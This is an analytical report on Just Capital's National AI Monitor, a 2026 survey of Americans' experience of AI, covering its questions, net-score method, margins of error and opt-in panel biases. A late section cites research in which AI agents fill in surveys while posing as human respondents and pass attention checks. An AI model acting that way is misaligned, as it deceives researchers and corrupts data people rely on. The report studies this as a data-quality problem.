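# Just Capital's National AI Monitor and Americans' experience of AI

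## What the National AI Monitor is and how it works

Just Capital's *National AI Monitor* is a monthly survey of US adults. In October 2026, its second edition showed that more people thought AI's effect on their own lives was good than thought it was bad, and productivity at work was a main reason. Public worry about AI safety was high at the time.

An office worker may save two hours a week with a chatbot and still fear where the technology is going. How much the first finding means depends a good deal on what respondents were rating and how the published scores were calculated, and both reflect the usual practices of the organization that runs the survey.

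### Just Capital

Just Capital is an American nonprofit that polls the public on how companies ought to behave and then ranks large companies by the results. Its best-known founder is Paul Tudor Jones II, a hedge fund manager who, as Easton (2015), in *This Big Investor Wants to Give Companies a Gold Star*, recounted, made his first fortune by predicting the stock market crash of October 1987. Easton likened the planned rankings to the Good Housekeeping Seal, a mark of approval that an American magazine gives to household products. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *JUST Capital*, a grant record, Jones set up the charity in 2013 with a group that included the writer Deepak Chopra and the media executive Arianna Huffington. (Just Capital's own announcements give 2014.)

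Just Capital polls the public first, then uses the results as the standard for its company rankings. It has questioned more than 225,000 Americans about capitalism and the role of large companies since 2015, according to its *Americans' Views on Business 2026* (2026). It then scores the companies in the Russell 1000, a stock index of roughly the thousand largest listed US firms. Just Capital's *The Data Driving a More Just Marketplace* describes an annual assessment of 29 issues and more than 400 data points, sorted under five "stakeholder" groups affected by a company's conduct: workers, customers, communities, the environment and shareholders. Most of the AI questionnaire concerns these same five groups.

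Companies can look up their results in Just Intelligence, Just Capital's data platform. Non-subscribers get a limited view of their own performance. Paying subscribers can also compare themselves with rivals of their choice, read examples of what other firms disclose, and model how a policy change would affect their scores. When it relaunched the platform in February 2026, Just Capital (2026) counted five Fortune 500 companies as early users of the paid version and said its role was changing "from an external evaluator to a performance partner."

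### Why it began the monitor, and its interests

Just Capital was polling on AI before it launched the monitor. Since fall 2025 it has run a quarterly survey that asks the public, institutional investors and corporate leaders what they expect of companies that build or use AI. With the monitor, Just Capital wanted people to report on their own lives. Its launch release of September 16, 2026, argued that current research mostly measures sentiment about AI "in the abstract," which gives leaders little useful information about what the technology is doing to people now. The criticism has some merit, because many polls ask questions such as whether AI will be good for the country, which people can answer even if they have never knowingly used it.

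Jones said in the same release that the monitor was meant for leaders in AI labs, business, markets, government and civil society, who could rely on it every month for an "unbiased, objective assessment." In his newsletter that week, Just Capital's chief executive, Martin Whittaker, told AI developers and the companies that deploy their products to treat the results as a guide to building trust in AI.

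The monitor is easy to confuse with the National AI Opinion Monitor, a separate academic project with which it shares no results. Rutgers University researchers lead that project, which tracks attitudes toward AI and its use. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* is an example of their work.

Some of Just Capital's interests bear on the subject. It sells a data product to companies, many of which deploy AI, and in February 2026 it said that its AI research would feed into that product. In a June 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Just Report*, it invited companies to comment on AI measures that it plans to add to its 2027 rankings. In September 2025 it hired a chief revenue officer to increase its earned income. Its board chair, Dan Schulman, is the chief executive of Verizon. Jones still trades in stock, bond, currency and commodity markets, according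 to Just Capital's biography of him, *Paul Tudor Jones ll*. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Goldman Sachs JUST U.S. Large Cap Equity ETF*, a fund traded like a share, follows an index based on Just Capital's rankings.

Sales still cover only a small part of Just Capital's budget. Its *Form 990* (2026), the annual return that US charities file with the tax authority, lists $504,041 of program revenue for 2025, about 6% of its $8,644,225 in program expenses. Foundations provide some of the rest. The Ford Foundation's *Just Capital Foundation, Inc*, a grant record, shows $400,000 of general support approved in September 2025. ProPublica's *Just Capital Foundation Inc*, a digest of the charity's tax filings, puts total revenue in 2024 at $11.8 million.

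It is hard to say whether these interests affect the results, or in which direction. Corporate customers may like to hear that the public is content with AI, but a service that shows companies where they fall short also depends on finding shortfalls. Just Capital does publish unwelcome news about the firms it courts. In August 2026 it checked what 1,002 large companies disclose on nine AI topics, such as human oversight and data protection, and reported that 498 disclosed nothing on any of them. Its *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026) appeared alongside that report. The tone of the monitor's releases is easier to judge. Whittaker presented the October results as a correction to the "assumption that Americans are against AI," so it makes sense to read the figures separately from that commentary.

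### The seven questions

Each respondent answers seven questions, according to Just Capital's method notes to both editions. The first is about AI's overall effect on the respondent to date. Five more, the role questions, each cover one stakeholder group. They are about AI's effect on the respondent as a worker, customer, community member and investor, and its effect on the environment. The seventh is about how optimistic the respondent is about where AI is headed and how it may affect them.

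These questions draw on personal experience to different degrees. A worker can usually tell whether a tool saves time, but almost nobody can observe from daily life how much water or power AI consumes. Answers to the environment question must therefore rest largely on news reports and general opinion, which is close to the abstract sentiment that Just Capital set out to avoid. The investor question has a milder form of the same problem, since a person with a retirement account would need some idea of what the account holds and why its value moved. The last question has a different weakness, because it asks for one rating of two outcomes that can differ. A respondent might expect AI to go badly for the country but well for a software engineer like themselves.

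None of the seven scores is specifically about safety. Fear of losing control of AI, or of its misuse, can affect how people rate the future or come up when they explain their answers, but the monitor doesn't score it separately. So when the October release contrasts positive experience with "broader safety concerns," it isn't comparing answers to a matching pair of questions.

Respondents answer every question on a five-point scale: "very negative," "somewhat negative," a neutral midpoint, "somewhat positive" and "very positive." The midpoint can reflect either little effect from AI or a mix of good and bad effects. A retired person whom AI has hardly touched may choose it, and so may a designer who works faster with AI but has lost two clients to it.

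Respondents can also choose a sixth answer, "I don't know", which is outside the scale. Just Capital added it so that unsure respondents are not counted as neutral. This is sensible for a survey about experience, because people often cannot tell whether AI was involved in something that happened to them. For instance, a bank customer whose loan application fails may not know whether software or a clerk made the decision.

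After every question except the last, respondents write a short answer to the question "why." Just Capital sorts these answers into themes, such as productivity or distrust, and prints a selection of them with each respondent's sex, age, income group and rating. The answers are the most distinctive part of the monitor, since a score alone does not show whether a worker is pleased about speed, quality or a rising wage. They need careful interpretation, because the method notes do not explain whether people or software sort them, or by what rules, and because each answer records the reason that came to mind while someone was filling in a form. Just Capital treats the themes as a "diagnostic" of how effectively companies are deploying AI. The themes can point to a complaint worth investigating, but they cannot establish whether a given company's system works well.

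### The net score

Just Capital summarizes the answers to each question as a net score, which is the percentage of people who gave either of the two positive answers minus the percentage who gave either of the two negative answers. The score can range from -100, if everyone answers negatively, to +100, if everyone answers positively.

The percentages leave out the people who answered "I don't know." Written as a formula, with P, M and N for the numbers of positive, neutral and negative answers:

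net score = 100 × (P − N) / (P + M + N)

The monitor excludes people who answer "don't know" when it calculates net scores. In an invented example, 20 of 100 respondents answer positively, 10 negatively and 30 neutrally, while 40 say they don't know. Among all 100 people, the net score would be 20% minus 10%, or +10. Without the 40, the positive share is 20 out of 60, or 33.3%, the negative share is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, and the net score is about +17. The score rises because the same positive and negative answers make up a larger share of a smaller group.

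The method divides the all-respondent score by the share of people who gave a rating. This never changes a score's sign, but it moves the score further from zero as more people answer "don't know". A score of +10 becomes 10.5 if 5% of people answer "don't know", and nearly 17 if 40% do. The adjustment therefore matters most on questions where many people are unsure, such as the effect on communities in the August edition. Two role questions with the same net score may also describe groups of quite different sizes.

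Just Capital has a fair argument for leaving "don't know" answers out of the score. Including them would treat those respondents as neutral, but a person who cannot tell what AI has done to their town has not reported that it did nothing. Because the score covers only people who have formed a view, readers need the "don't know" percentage next to it to see how much of the public it includes.

The net score also hides how divided people are. It is +10 if 55% are positive and 45% negative, but also if 10% are positive, 90% neutral and nobody negative. Nor does it measure strength of feeling. It counts "very negative" and "somewhat negative" answers the same, so it would not change if half of the somewhat negative respondents became very negative from one month to the next. The positive and negative percentages are therefore useful wherever Just Capital gives them.

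### Respondents and dates

The Harris Poll, a commercial polling company, conducted both editions online. This report calls them the August and September editions, after Just Capital's labels.

| | August edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|
| Field dates | August 13–17, 2026 | September 30 – October 2, 2026 |
| US adults surveyed | 1,008 | 1,010 |
| Stated credible interval | ±3.5 points | ±3.6 points |
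| Release | September 16, 2026 | October 2026 |

The September edition appeared in October because Harris conducted the interviews from September 30 to October 2. The edition is evidently named for the month in which interviewing began. About six weeks passed between the end of the first round and the start of the second, so "monthly" is approximate. As of December 4, 2026, Just Capital listed no third edition among its polls.

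The meaning of a survey's ± figure depends on how its respondents were chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. The Pew Research Center, for example, draws respondents at random from a standing panel, takes extra people from some small groups, then uses weights to correct for the unequal chances. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often in return for small rewards. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of joining such a pool, so the textbook margin of sampling error, which the ± figure usually reports, has no firm basis for opt-in surveys.

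Just Capital acknowledges this limit for another of its polls, a September 2026 survey on AI safety and China, stating that it used opt-in panels and that no theoretical sampling error can be calculated for it. The monitor's notes do not describe how Harris recruited the respondents. They give a 95% Bayesian credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to a statistical model. If half of the September respondents gave a certain answer, the model would put the true share between 46.4% and 53.6%, provided that its assumptions about who took part are sound. An outsider checking those assumptions would want to see how Harris weighted the answers and how many people were in each subgroup, which Just Capital discloses on request.

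## What the August and September editions found

In both editions, many more people said AI had affected them positively than negatively. The overall net score was +35 in August and +37 in September. Respondents rated AI's effect on their work highest, and only the environment question had a score below zero. They were much less positive about the next few years than about their experience so far.

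Just Capital has since released a third edition. It was missing from the organization's list of polls in early December, but Just Capital's newsroom carries the announcement, dated November 18, 2026. Harris interviewed 1,008 adults for it from October 19 to 21, only 17 days after finishing the September edition. The announcement gives the net scores for all three:

| Question | August edition | September edition | Third edition (October) |
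|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect to date | +35 | +37 | +42 |
| As a worker | +48 | +44 | +47 |
| As a customer | +21 | +25 | +26 |
| As a community member | +7 | +12 | +15 |
| As an investor | +21 | +24 | +31 |
| On the environment | -17 | -12 | -9 |
| Outlook for the next few years | +15 | +12 | +14 |

### The August edition

In August, 56% of respondents said AI was having a positive effect on them and 21% said a negative one, a net score of +35. For their work, the figures were 57% and 9%, a net score of +48. Just Capital reported this as AI's greatest positive effect, which is true of the net score. But the share of positive answers was almost the same for both questions, and the net scores differ mainly because far fewer people said AI was bad for their work. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of them thought AI was bad for them overall but not bad for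 their work.

On the environment, 23% of respondents saw a positive effect and 40% a negative one, for a balance of -17. The remaining 37% presumably chose the neutral midpoint. This score is best treated as a measure of opinion rather than experience.

Subtracting the percentages gives exactly the published score for all three of these questions. If many people had answered "I don't know" and the percentages included them, the published scores would be further from zero than these differences. So either very few people were unsure, or the percentages leave them out too.

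The work question makes the second explanation more likely. Only about six in ten American adults have a job, and nothing in the method notes suggests that Harris asked only them. If 57% of all adults had benefited from AI at work, that would include nearly every worker in the country. More probably, many retired people and others without jobs answered "I don't know" and were excluded from the calculation. Some may also have rated AI's effect on work in general. The 57% is almost certainly not the share of American adults whose own job AI has improved, though Whittaker's newsletter reported it as "57% of Americans."

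Just Capital called the August customer results mixed. The score was +21, and respondents gave high priority to the human touch. These results are compatible, since a shopper may like getting an instant answer about a delivery and still want to speak to a person when the parcel is lost.

The community score was only +7, and many respondents were not sure how AI was affecting the place where they lived. The score reflects a slight positive lean among those who had a view, and is weak evidence that AI was either helping or harming American communities.

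Forty-two percent said AI had had no effect on their investments. The launch release went further, saying a majority of Americans were unaware of whether they were gaining financially from AI. Both statements can be true if at least another 8% answered "I don't know." If the 42% is the neutral share of those who gave a rating, the published score of +21 implies that about 40% were positive and 19% negative.

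Whittaker called the investment finding "key." He argued that people who see AI's benefits going to fewer and fewer others are likely to stop believing in capitalism and democracy. But at least some of the 42% may be right to report no effect, because they have little invested. In a later newsletter, Whittaker cited Gallup figures showing that 59% of Americans have an active 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, but only 28% of workers earning less than $50,000 do. This doesn't remove Whittaker's worry about who gains, but the answers may reflect who owns shares more than what people have noticed.

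The outlook score was +15, 20 points below the score for AI's effect to date. Whittaker connected the lower score to concern about safety, local jobs and the environment, and to the number of people who saw no effect on their savings. He said this "appears to add up to greater skepticism" about the future. His caution was justified because Just Capital didn't ask people to explain their outlook answers and had to infer the reasons from what they wrote about other questions.

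### The September edition and after

Just Capital's announcement of the September edition is undated. Whittaker's newsletter placed it in the week that third-quarter earnings season began, which means mid-October.

Compared with August, five scores rose and two fell, none by more than five points. Just Capital found none of the changes statistically significant, meaning that differences of this size could easily arise because Harris interviewed a different set of people. Neither the fall in the work score from +48 to +44 nor the rise in the community score from +7 to +12 is therefore good evidence of a real change.

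Between the two surveys, AI leaders published manifestos on safety in September, and OpenAI cancelled a model update over safety concerns. This is why Just Capital stressed in its headline that Americans remained positive "despite broader safety concerns." Ratings of personal experience held up, which isn't very surprising, because such news doesn't change how useful people found the AI tools they had already used. The outlook question should be more sensitive to the news. Its score fell from +15 to +12, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, though a survey of about a thousand people could also miss a real drop of a few points.

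The announcement added that optimism "wanes markedly compared to sentiment today." This compares two questions within the same survey, the outlook at +12 and the effect to date at +37, and doesn't describe a drop since August. The gap between them was 20 points in August, 25 in September and 28 in the third edition. It grew mainly because people's ratings of the effect to date rose, while the outlook hardly moved.

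In the third edition, Just Capital could compare results about two months apart. It found no significant change since September, but significant rises since August on the questions about communities, investments and the environment. The overall score rose seven points, from +35 to +42, but Just Capital did not list this rise as significant. It described the trend as "positive or remaining steady across every measure," which is fair if a one-point fall counts as steady, since work and the outlook both ended one point lower than they started.

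The three questions with significant rises are the ones people can least answer from their daily lives. The work score, arguably the best measure of direct experience, was flat. If AI tools had become noticeably more useful to people between August and October, that score would probably have risen first. The rises may instead reflect what people had read or heard, or the state of the stock market.

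The investor score rose ten points, more than any other, and the stock market is an especially plausible influence on it. A 34-year-old man explained his very positive rating in September with "My 401k is doing pretty well and AI is driving the market." Harris finished the third survey on October 21, before the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 4% after the November 3 elections as investors sold technology and AI shares. If the investor score drops in the next edition while the others hold steady, that would suggest that people have been basing their ratings on their account balances.

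### The reasons people gave

In August, 27% of the written answers explaining a good rating mentioned productivity or better-quality work, 19% mentioned efficiency or saving time, and 8% mentioned automating routine tasks. These themes all concern getting things done, and they overlap a good deal, since someone who hands routine tasks to software also saves time and gets more done. If Just Capital placed each answer under a single theme, the three account for 54% of the positive answers.

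These are shares of positive answers, so they would be smaller as shares of the public. Whittaker's newsletter gave them directly after the work result. If they refer to that question, and everyone who was positive about work wrote a reason, the 27% who mentioned productivity or quality are about 15% of the people who rated AI's effect on their work. All three themes together make up about 31% of that group.

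For September, Just Capital listed three sources of positive experience and three of negative experience, without percentages. It called productivity at work a primary driver of positive experience, but it is unclear how far productivity led the other two. A 39-year-old man wrote, "I can do 10x the work I used to do." The second positive source was speed, convenience and personalization for customers, and the third was gains on investments.

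Among the negatives, Just Capital listed environmental damage first, including data centers, water and electricity use, and strain on the power grid. It also listed distrust and job loss. A 65-year-old woman who distrusted both AI and its makers wrote, "I don't think it can be controlled."

In the third edition's list, Just Capital now described the benefit at work as being able to focus on more fulfilling tasks, and it added solutions to everyday problems in communities. The list no longer included distrust or gains on investments, even though the investor score had just reached its highest level. So the lists are probably better understood as a selection of common or interesting themes than as a ranking, and a theme's absence one month doesn't mean that people stopped mentioning it.

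Written answers are useful for showing what comes to mind when people think about AI and how they understood the question. The 65-year-old woman explained her very negative rating of AI's overall effect on her so far with a belief about whether anyone can control the technology. A 19-year-old woman, explaining a very negative rating of AI's effect on her as a worker, wrote that AI was taking "people's jobs." In the third edition, by contrast, a 32-year-old woman in Ohio wrote that she had lost her own job to AI. Just Capital files both of these answers about jobs under job loss, but only the Ohio woman's reports something that happened to the respondent. The monitor's results evidently include some general opinion about AI, even when the question is about personal experience.

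The same is true of good ratings. A 33-year-old man in California was very positive about AI in his community because, he wrote, it improves the local traffic system and cuts congestion. He may have noticed shorter drives, but he would have needed another source to know that AI was the reason.

The answers can't establish why respondents chose their ratings. Respondents pick a rating first and explain it afterwards, and a person who likes new technology may give time savings as the reason because it is easy to put into words. People who already like AI may also use it more, and so have more stories about its usefulness. To find out whether productivity gains make people feel better about AI, a researcher would need to compare similar workers with and without the tools, or follow the same workers before and after they got them. The "10x" figure is one man's estimate, not a measurement of output,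 so it doesn't show whether such gains are real.

The printed quotations need even more caution than the themes. Just Capital printed seven in the September announcement and five in the one for the third edition, all from people who had chosen "very positive" or "very negative." The large neutral groups in August suggest that many people hold moderate or neutral views, but none of them are quoted. The quotations alone would suggest a country split between enthusiasts and opponents.

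Some of the quotations are also oddly polished. A self-employed 58-year-old man wrote that AI lets him focus on "high-level strategy, business growth, and new niche markets." Two women, one in each announcement, gave nearly the same answer about companies' use of AI. Both praised convenience, personalization and faster support, then worried about privacy. Respondents to online surveys can easily have a chatbot write their answers, and Just Capital's notes don't mention any check for this, though people may simply write this way when a form asks them for a reason. A few machine-written answers would barely affect the net scores, since people can still choose their own ratings. They would affect the themes more, because a chatbot asked why AI is useful at work will very likely mention saving time.

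### Differences between groups

In the September edition, Just Capital reported that worries about jobs, the environment and the trustworthiness of AI models worsened people's view of the future, especially among women, people with lower incomes and older adults. As in August, Just Capital inferred the link between those worries and the outlook score.

According to the third edition's announcement, full-time workers, college graduates and people aged 35 to 44 had a positive outlook on balance. Retired people, people without jobs, people who had attended college without getting a degree, and those aged 65 and over were negative on balance. The national outlook score of +14 therefore averages groups that disagree about whether AI will be good for them.

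Whittaker's explanation, that people feel better about AI when they see real opportunities in it for themselves, fits the pattern well. A full-time office worker can use AI to finish a report sooner, while a retired person doesn't get that benefit and may still worry about scams or the electricity bill. But the groups overlap so much that age or education could also explain the pattern. Most people over 65 are retired, and college graduates are more likely than others to have jobs, particularly jobs where a chatbot is useful. Separating the effect of having work from the effects of age and education would require comparing, for example, employed and retired people of the same age and schooling. With about a thousand respondents, many of those comparisons would rest on a few dozen people.

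Optimism about AI doesn't seem to follow age in a simple way either. Just Capital singled out people aged 35 to 44, rather than the youngest adults, as hopeful. In its separate survey of 1,007 people aged 18 to 25, which Harris conducted in late August, respondents were only tentatively optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and more concerned about its effect on the country. Young women were particularly pessimistic. Of all respondents, 47% worried that AI would make it harder to get an entry-level job in their field.

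Two issues of Whittaker's newsletter suggest how large the gaps may be. In one, 35% of women and 54% of men expected AI to improve their lives. In the other, Just Capital's *36% of Recent Grads Would Use AI-Freed Time to Build Something*, the share was 34% among people earning under $50,000 and between 44% and 48% in higher brackets. The newsletter doesn't name the survey behind either set of figures. Both may come from the survey of young adults, so they can't be treated as monitor results, although the gaps run in the same direction as those in the September edition.

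### Whittaker's reading

When Whittaker presented the September edition, he suggested that few signals in the debate about AI are as "underappreciated" as Americans' optimism.

The monitor's highest scores come from people describing what AI has done for them so far, so "optimism" is a poor word for those results. Only the question about the future asks how optimistic people are, and its September score was +12, level with communities and above only the environment. Whittaker himself had spoken of skepticism about the future in the September 16 launch release, when the outlook score he had was slightly higher than the one he had in October.

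The surveys give better support to a narrower claim. In all three editions, people who thought AI had been good for them outnumbered those who thought it had been bad by at least 35 percentage points. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that most Americans have had bad experiences with AI, unless the sample was badly skewed.

Whether people are wrong to think other Americans are "against AI" depends on what "against" means. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reported an October AI sentiment index of 42 out of 100, more negative than positive. Another Just Capital survey, the day after Harris finished interviewing for the August edition, found that 72% of adults supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully. Daily AI users, who presumably have the most to gain from AI at work, were if anything more supportive,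 at 78%. A good personal experience with AI therefore doesn't imply approval of how companies are developing it.

Whittaker's account had become more cautious by November. In the announcement of the third edition, he saw "early signs" that a person may be content with what AI does for them and still fear its effect on society. A day earlier, in a Fortune op-ed, *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era* (2026), he had cited a different Just Capital survey, in which three in four Americans thought the country's best days of innovation were happening now or still to come, but only half said the current form of capitalism gives people like them a fair shot at getting ahead. He concluded that Americans believe the economic system is working for someone else. The monitor could test that idea more directly with a question about who respondents think is getting most of the benefit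 from AI, but none of its seven questions covers this.

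## How precise and how representative the scores are

Just Capital gives a precision of ±3.5 points for the August edition and ±3.6 for the September edition. These figures apply to a single percentage, such as the 56% who said in August that AI was having a positive effect on them. A net score combines two percentages, so it is less precise, and a change between two editions is less precise still. The figures also account only for chance in who took part, not for any differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't.

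### The margin of a net score

Election reporters face the same problem when they compare a candidate's lead with the margin of error for one candidate's share. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, solve it by giving every respondent a number: 1 for supporters of the first candidate, -1 for supporters of the second and 0 for everyone else. The average is the lead. In the monitor, a positive answer would count as 1, a negative answer as -1 and a neutral answer as 0, and the average times 100 is the net score.

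Let P and N now stand for the shares of positive and negative answers, not their numbers. A variance is the average of the squared values minus the square of the average. Since 1 and -1 both have a square of 1, the average of the squares is P + N, and the average itself is P − N. Dividing by the number of respondents, n, gives the variance of the score:

variance = [P + N − (P − N)²] / n

For the overall question in August, P is 0.56, N is 0.21 and n is 1,008. The part in brackets is 0.77 − 0.35², or 0.6475. Dividing by 1,008 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0253. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.0 points.

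That would be right for a simple random sample, in which everybody has the same chance of selection and everybody selected takes part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) calculates a margin of ±3.1 points for 1,000 such interviews, but warns that the real margin is larger in many, perhaps most, surveys. One reason is weighting. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster counts each of them as more than one person, and the result then depends heavily on a few people. The design effect measures how much weighting raises the variance.

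Just Capital doesn't publish the weights, but their effect on precision can be estimated from Harris's stated margin of ±3.5 points. That is about 1.13 times the 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size. Scaling the 5.0 points by the same ratio gives about 5.6. The implied design effect is about 1.3, so the 1,008 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 780.

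| August question | Positive | Negative | Net score | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect to date | 56% | 21% | +35 | ±5.0 | ±5.6 |
| As a worker | 57% | 9% | +48 | ±4.0 | ±4.6 |
| On the environment | 23% | 40% | -17 | ±4.8 | ±5.4 |

The scaling assumes that Harris widened the monitor's interval because of weighting, and that weighting affects a net score about as much as it affects a single percentage. Another Just Capital survey run by Harris gives some support to the first assumption. It covered 1,007 people aged 18 to 25, almost the same sample size as the monitor's, but Just Capital gives its margin as ±3.1 points, the figure for a simple random sample. Uneven weights are the most likely reason for the monitor's wider interval.

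The calculation also counts all 1,008 respondents, including those who answered "I don't know." Just Capital leaves those people out of its scores, so the true sample is smaller and the true margin of error larger. If 10% of respondents answered "I don't know" to the overall question, the margin would be about 5.9 points. On a question where 40% did, a score with the same split would have a margin of about 7.3 points.

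None of this undermines the main result, because a score of +35 with a margin of 5.6 points means a range from about +29 to +41, well above zero. The August community score of +7 is much less certain, because many respondents were unsure and its margin is probably nearly 7 points.

Scores for subgroups are far less precise. The score for a group of 250 people, such as one age bracket, has a margin of error of about 11 points if the group's answers are split like those of the whole sample. Two groups of that size would need to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance. Just Capital notes only that the interval "will be wider among subsets" of the population, so readers can't tell which of the differences it reports between groups are that large relative to their margins.

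### What "no significant change" means

Harris interviews new people for each edition, so each score has its own error. When two scores each have a margin of error of 5.6 points, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of 5.6² + 5.6², or about 8 points.

Just Capital's significance tests fit this threshold well. Between August and the third edition, the scores for communities, investments and the environment rose by 8, 10 and 8 points, and Just Capital called all three rises significant. It didn't list the 7-point rise in the overall score among the significant changes. A threshold of 8 points would sort these four changes in almost the same way, though two of them equal the threshold.

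The overall score rose by 2 points from August to September. The margin of error on that change is 8 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. Opinion may therefore have shifted even though the change is not statistically significant. If the true score had fallen by 5 points, two surveys of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a significant fall. A change would have to be about 11 points for the surveys to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

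Harris finished the August interviews on August 17 and began the next round on September 30. Public concern about AI rose quickly in September, between the two rounds, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The outlook score, the one most likely to reflect that concern, fell from +15 to +12. If its margin of error is similar to the overall score's, the true change was somewhere between a fall of 11 points and a rise of 5. The two editions rule out a collapse in optimism but not a loss of several points, which would be a considerable effect for a few weeks of news.

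Even a clear fall wouldn't have shown that the alarm caused it, because share prices, the job market and AI products can all change in six weeks. Some changes may also cancel out: people might have become more frightened of AI in September while finding more uses for it, leaving the overall score almost the same. Separating the alarm's effect from the others would require comparing people who had followed the news with similar people who hadn't, and the monitor has no questions about news.

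Comparisons within one edition are more reliable. In September the outlook score was 25 points below the score for AI's effect to date, a gap far too large to be due to sampling error. The same people answered both questions, and someone unusually keen on AI will tend to raise both scores, so much of the chance error cancels out.

### Who answers online surveys

The monitor's respondents very probably came from opt-in panels, as did those in Just Capital's September survey on AI safety and China. Pollsters mostly report credible intervals for such samples.

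According to AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012), the results of such polls can look more accurate than they are if the assumptions behind the interval fail, and those assumptions are hard to check. Probability samples have a milder version of this problem, since most people invited don't take part. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) says that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, because sampling is only one source of error.

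Researchers can measure how far off panels have been by asking questions to which the government already has good answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes such a test from summer 2021, with 29,937 interviews. Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability panels, then compared the results with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points, a reason for caution about findings on young people from such panels.

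Errors of this kind can add up in a net score. If the August survey overstated the positive share by 5.8 points and understated the negative share by as much, the true overall score would be about +23 instead of +35. That is still clearly positive, but the same error would make the community score negative instead of +7. Nobody has a benchmark for how Americans experience AI, so the actual error could be smaller or larger than Pew's average.

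Some of the error comes from people who don't answer honestly. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020). They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. Between 4% and 7% of respondents from opt-in sources met this definition, compared with 1% in panels recruited by post from random addresses.

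These respondents tend to answer positively rather than at random. Of those Kennedy and colleagues flagged, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, a combination few sincere people would choose. Some seemed to think they were doing market research and wrote "Great product" regardless of the question. Removing the flagged respondents lowered by two percentage points the share of people in the opt-in panels who thought the country was heading in the right direction. The monitor asks people to rate a technology from "very negative" to "very positive," so the same habit could skew its scores.

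As a rough calculation, suppose that 6% of the August respondents were bogus, and that 80% of them answered positively and 10% negatively. Without them, the overall score would drop from +35 to about +33. The environment score would drop more, from -17 to about -23, because bogus positive answers distort a score most where sincere answers are negative. If the public were evenly divided, more than a third of the sample would have to be bogus and always answer positively to produce a score of +35. No study of opt-in panels cited in this section found a bogus share close to that.

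The pollster's checks can remove some bad interviews, but the usual ones are weak. In the 2019 data that Kennedy and colleagues used, 84% of bogus respondents passed an attention check, which tells people to pick a particular answer, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast. More recently, SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* found that nearly 9% of an opt-in sample failed at least two of its checks. About 7% claimed to receive workers' compensation, Social Security and food assistance at the same time, which is very rare. SSRS could remove many of these people by training software on the answer patterns of a probability sample, but the software did much worse without one. SSRS has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to a probability panel, though the finding agrees with Pew's.

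Sincere respondents can also be unrepresentative. Everyone in an online panel uses the internet, and people who take surveys for small rewards probably use it a lot. Pew Research Center lists internet frequency among the "known online panel biases" that it corrects by weighting, and Rutgers weights its AI survey by internet use. In the monitor, this bias would make Americans' experience of AI look better than it is, since people who spend more time online have had more chances to find a chatbot useful.

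Having too many daily AI users in the panel may shift the score by only a few points. In a hypothetical example, 30% of adults use AI every day and have a net score of +70, while everyone else has a score of +20. The score for the whole public is then +35, but if daily users make up 40% of the panel, the survey's score will be +40. Weighting by age, sex and education won't correct this unless daily users differ from other people only in those respects. For the September survey on AI safety and China, Just Capital listed weights for gender, age, race, education, region and party, but not for internet use. It is unknown whether the monitor uses the same list.

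### Answers written by AI

Anyone using a survey about AI now has to consider that AI may have filled it in. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* describes two ways this can happen. A person can ask a chatbot for answers and copy them into the form, or an AI agent can complete the survey alone. In the first case the respondent's ratings stay more or less intact, but in the second none of the answers reflect a person's experience.

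*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Westwood in which more than a third of respondents on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, admitted using a language model for open-ended answers. It's unclear how well that figure applies to Harris's respondents, who may have different habits and rewards. Westwood also built agents that passed conventional attention checks 99.8% of the time, though this doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) concludes that checks designed to catch inattentive people may no longer tell people from machines.

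AI-generated survey answers are harder to detect when the cheater puts in more effort. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and mixed them with human ones. Existing detectors easily spotted text from simple use of a chatbot, but did little better than guessing when an agent played a consistent person throughout the survey. Such agents still left traces in their behavior, and combining several of these improved detection considerably. The monitor's "why" answers are still hard to check because many are only a sentence or two long, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) notes that detectors are unreliable even on longer texts.

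More encouragingly, *A Penny for Your Prompts* also reports that browser agents running on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. But asking human respondents not to use AI had relatively little effect.

One of the polished quotations in the monitor's September announcement, from a 42-year-old woman, has the British spelling "personalised." A single spelling doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the answer, but a pollster with data on typing speed and pasted text could investigate. People who use a chatbot to answer a survey question are also AI users, and the reasons they submit are likely to be fluent and favorable. Interviews completed entirely by software would be worse, because they would also affect the net scores, in a direction that is hard to predict.

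### Why use such panels at all

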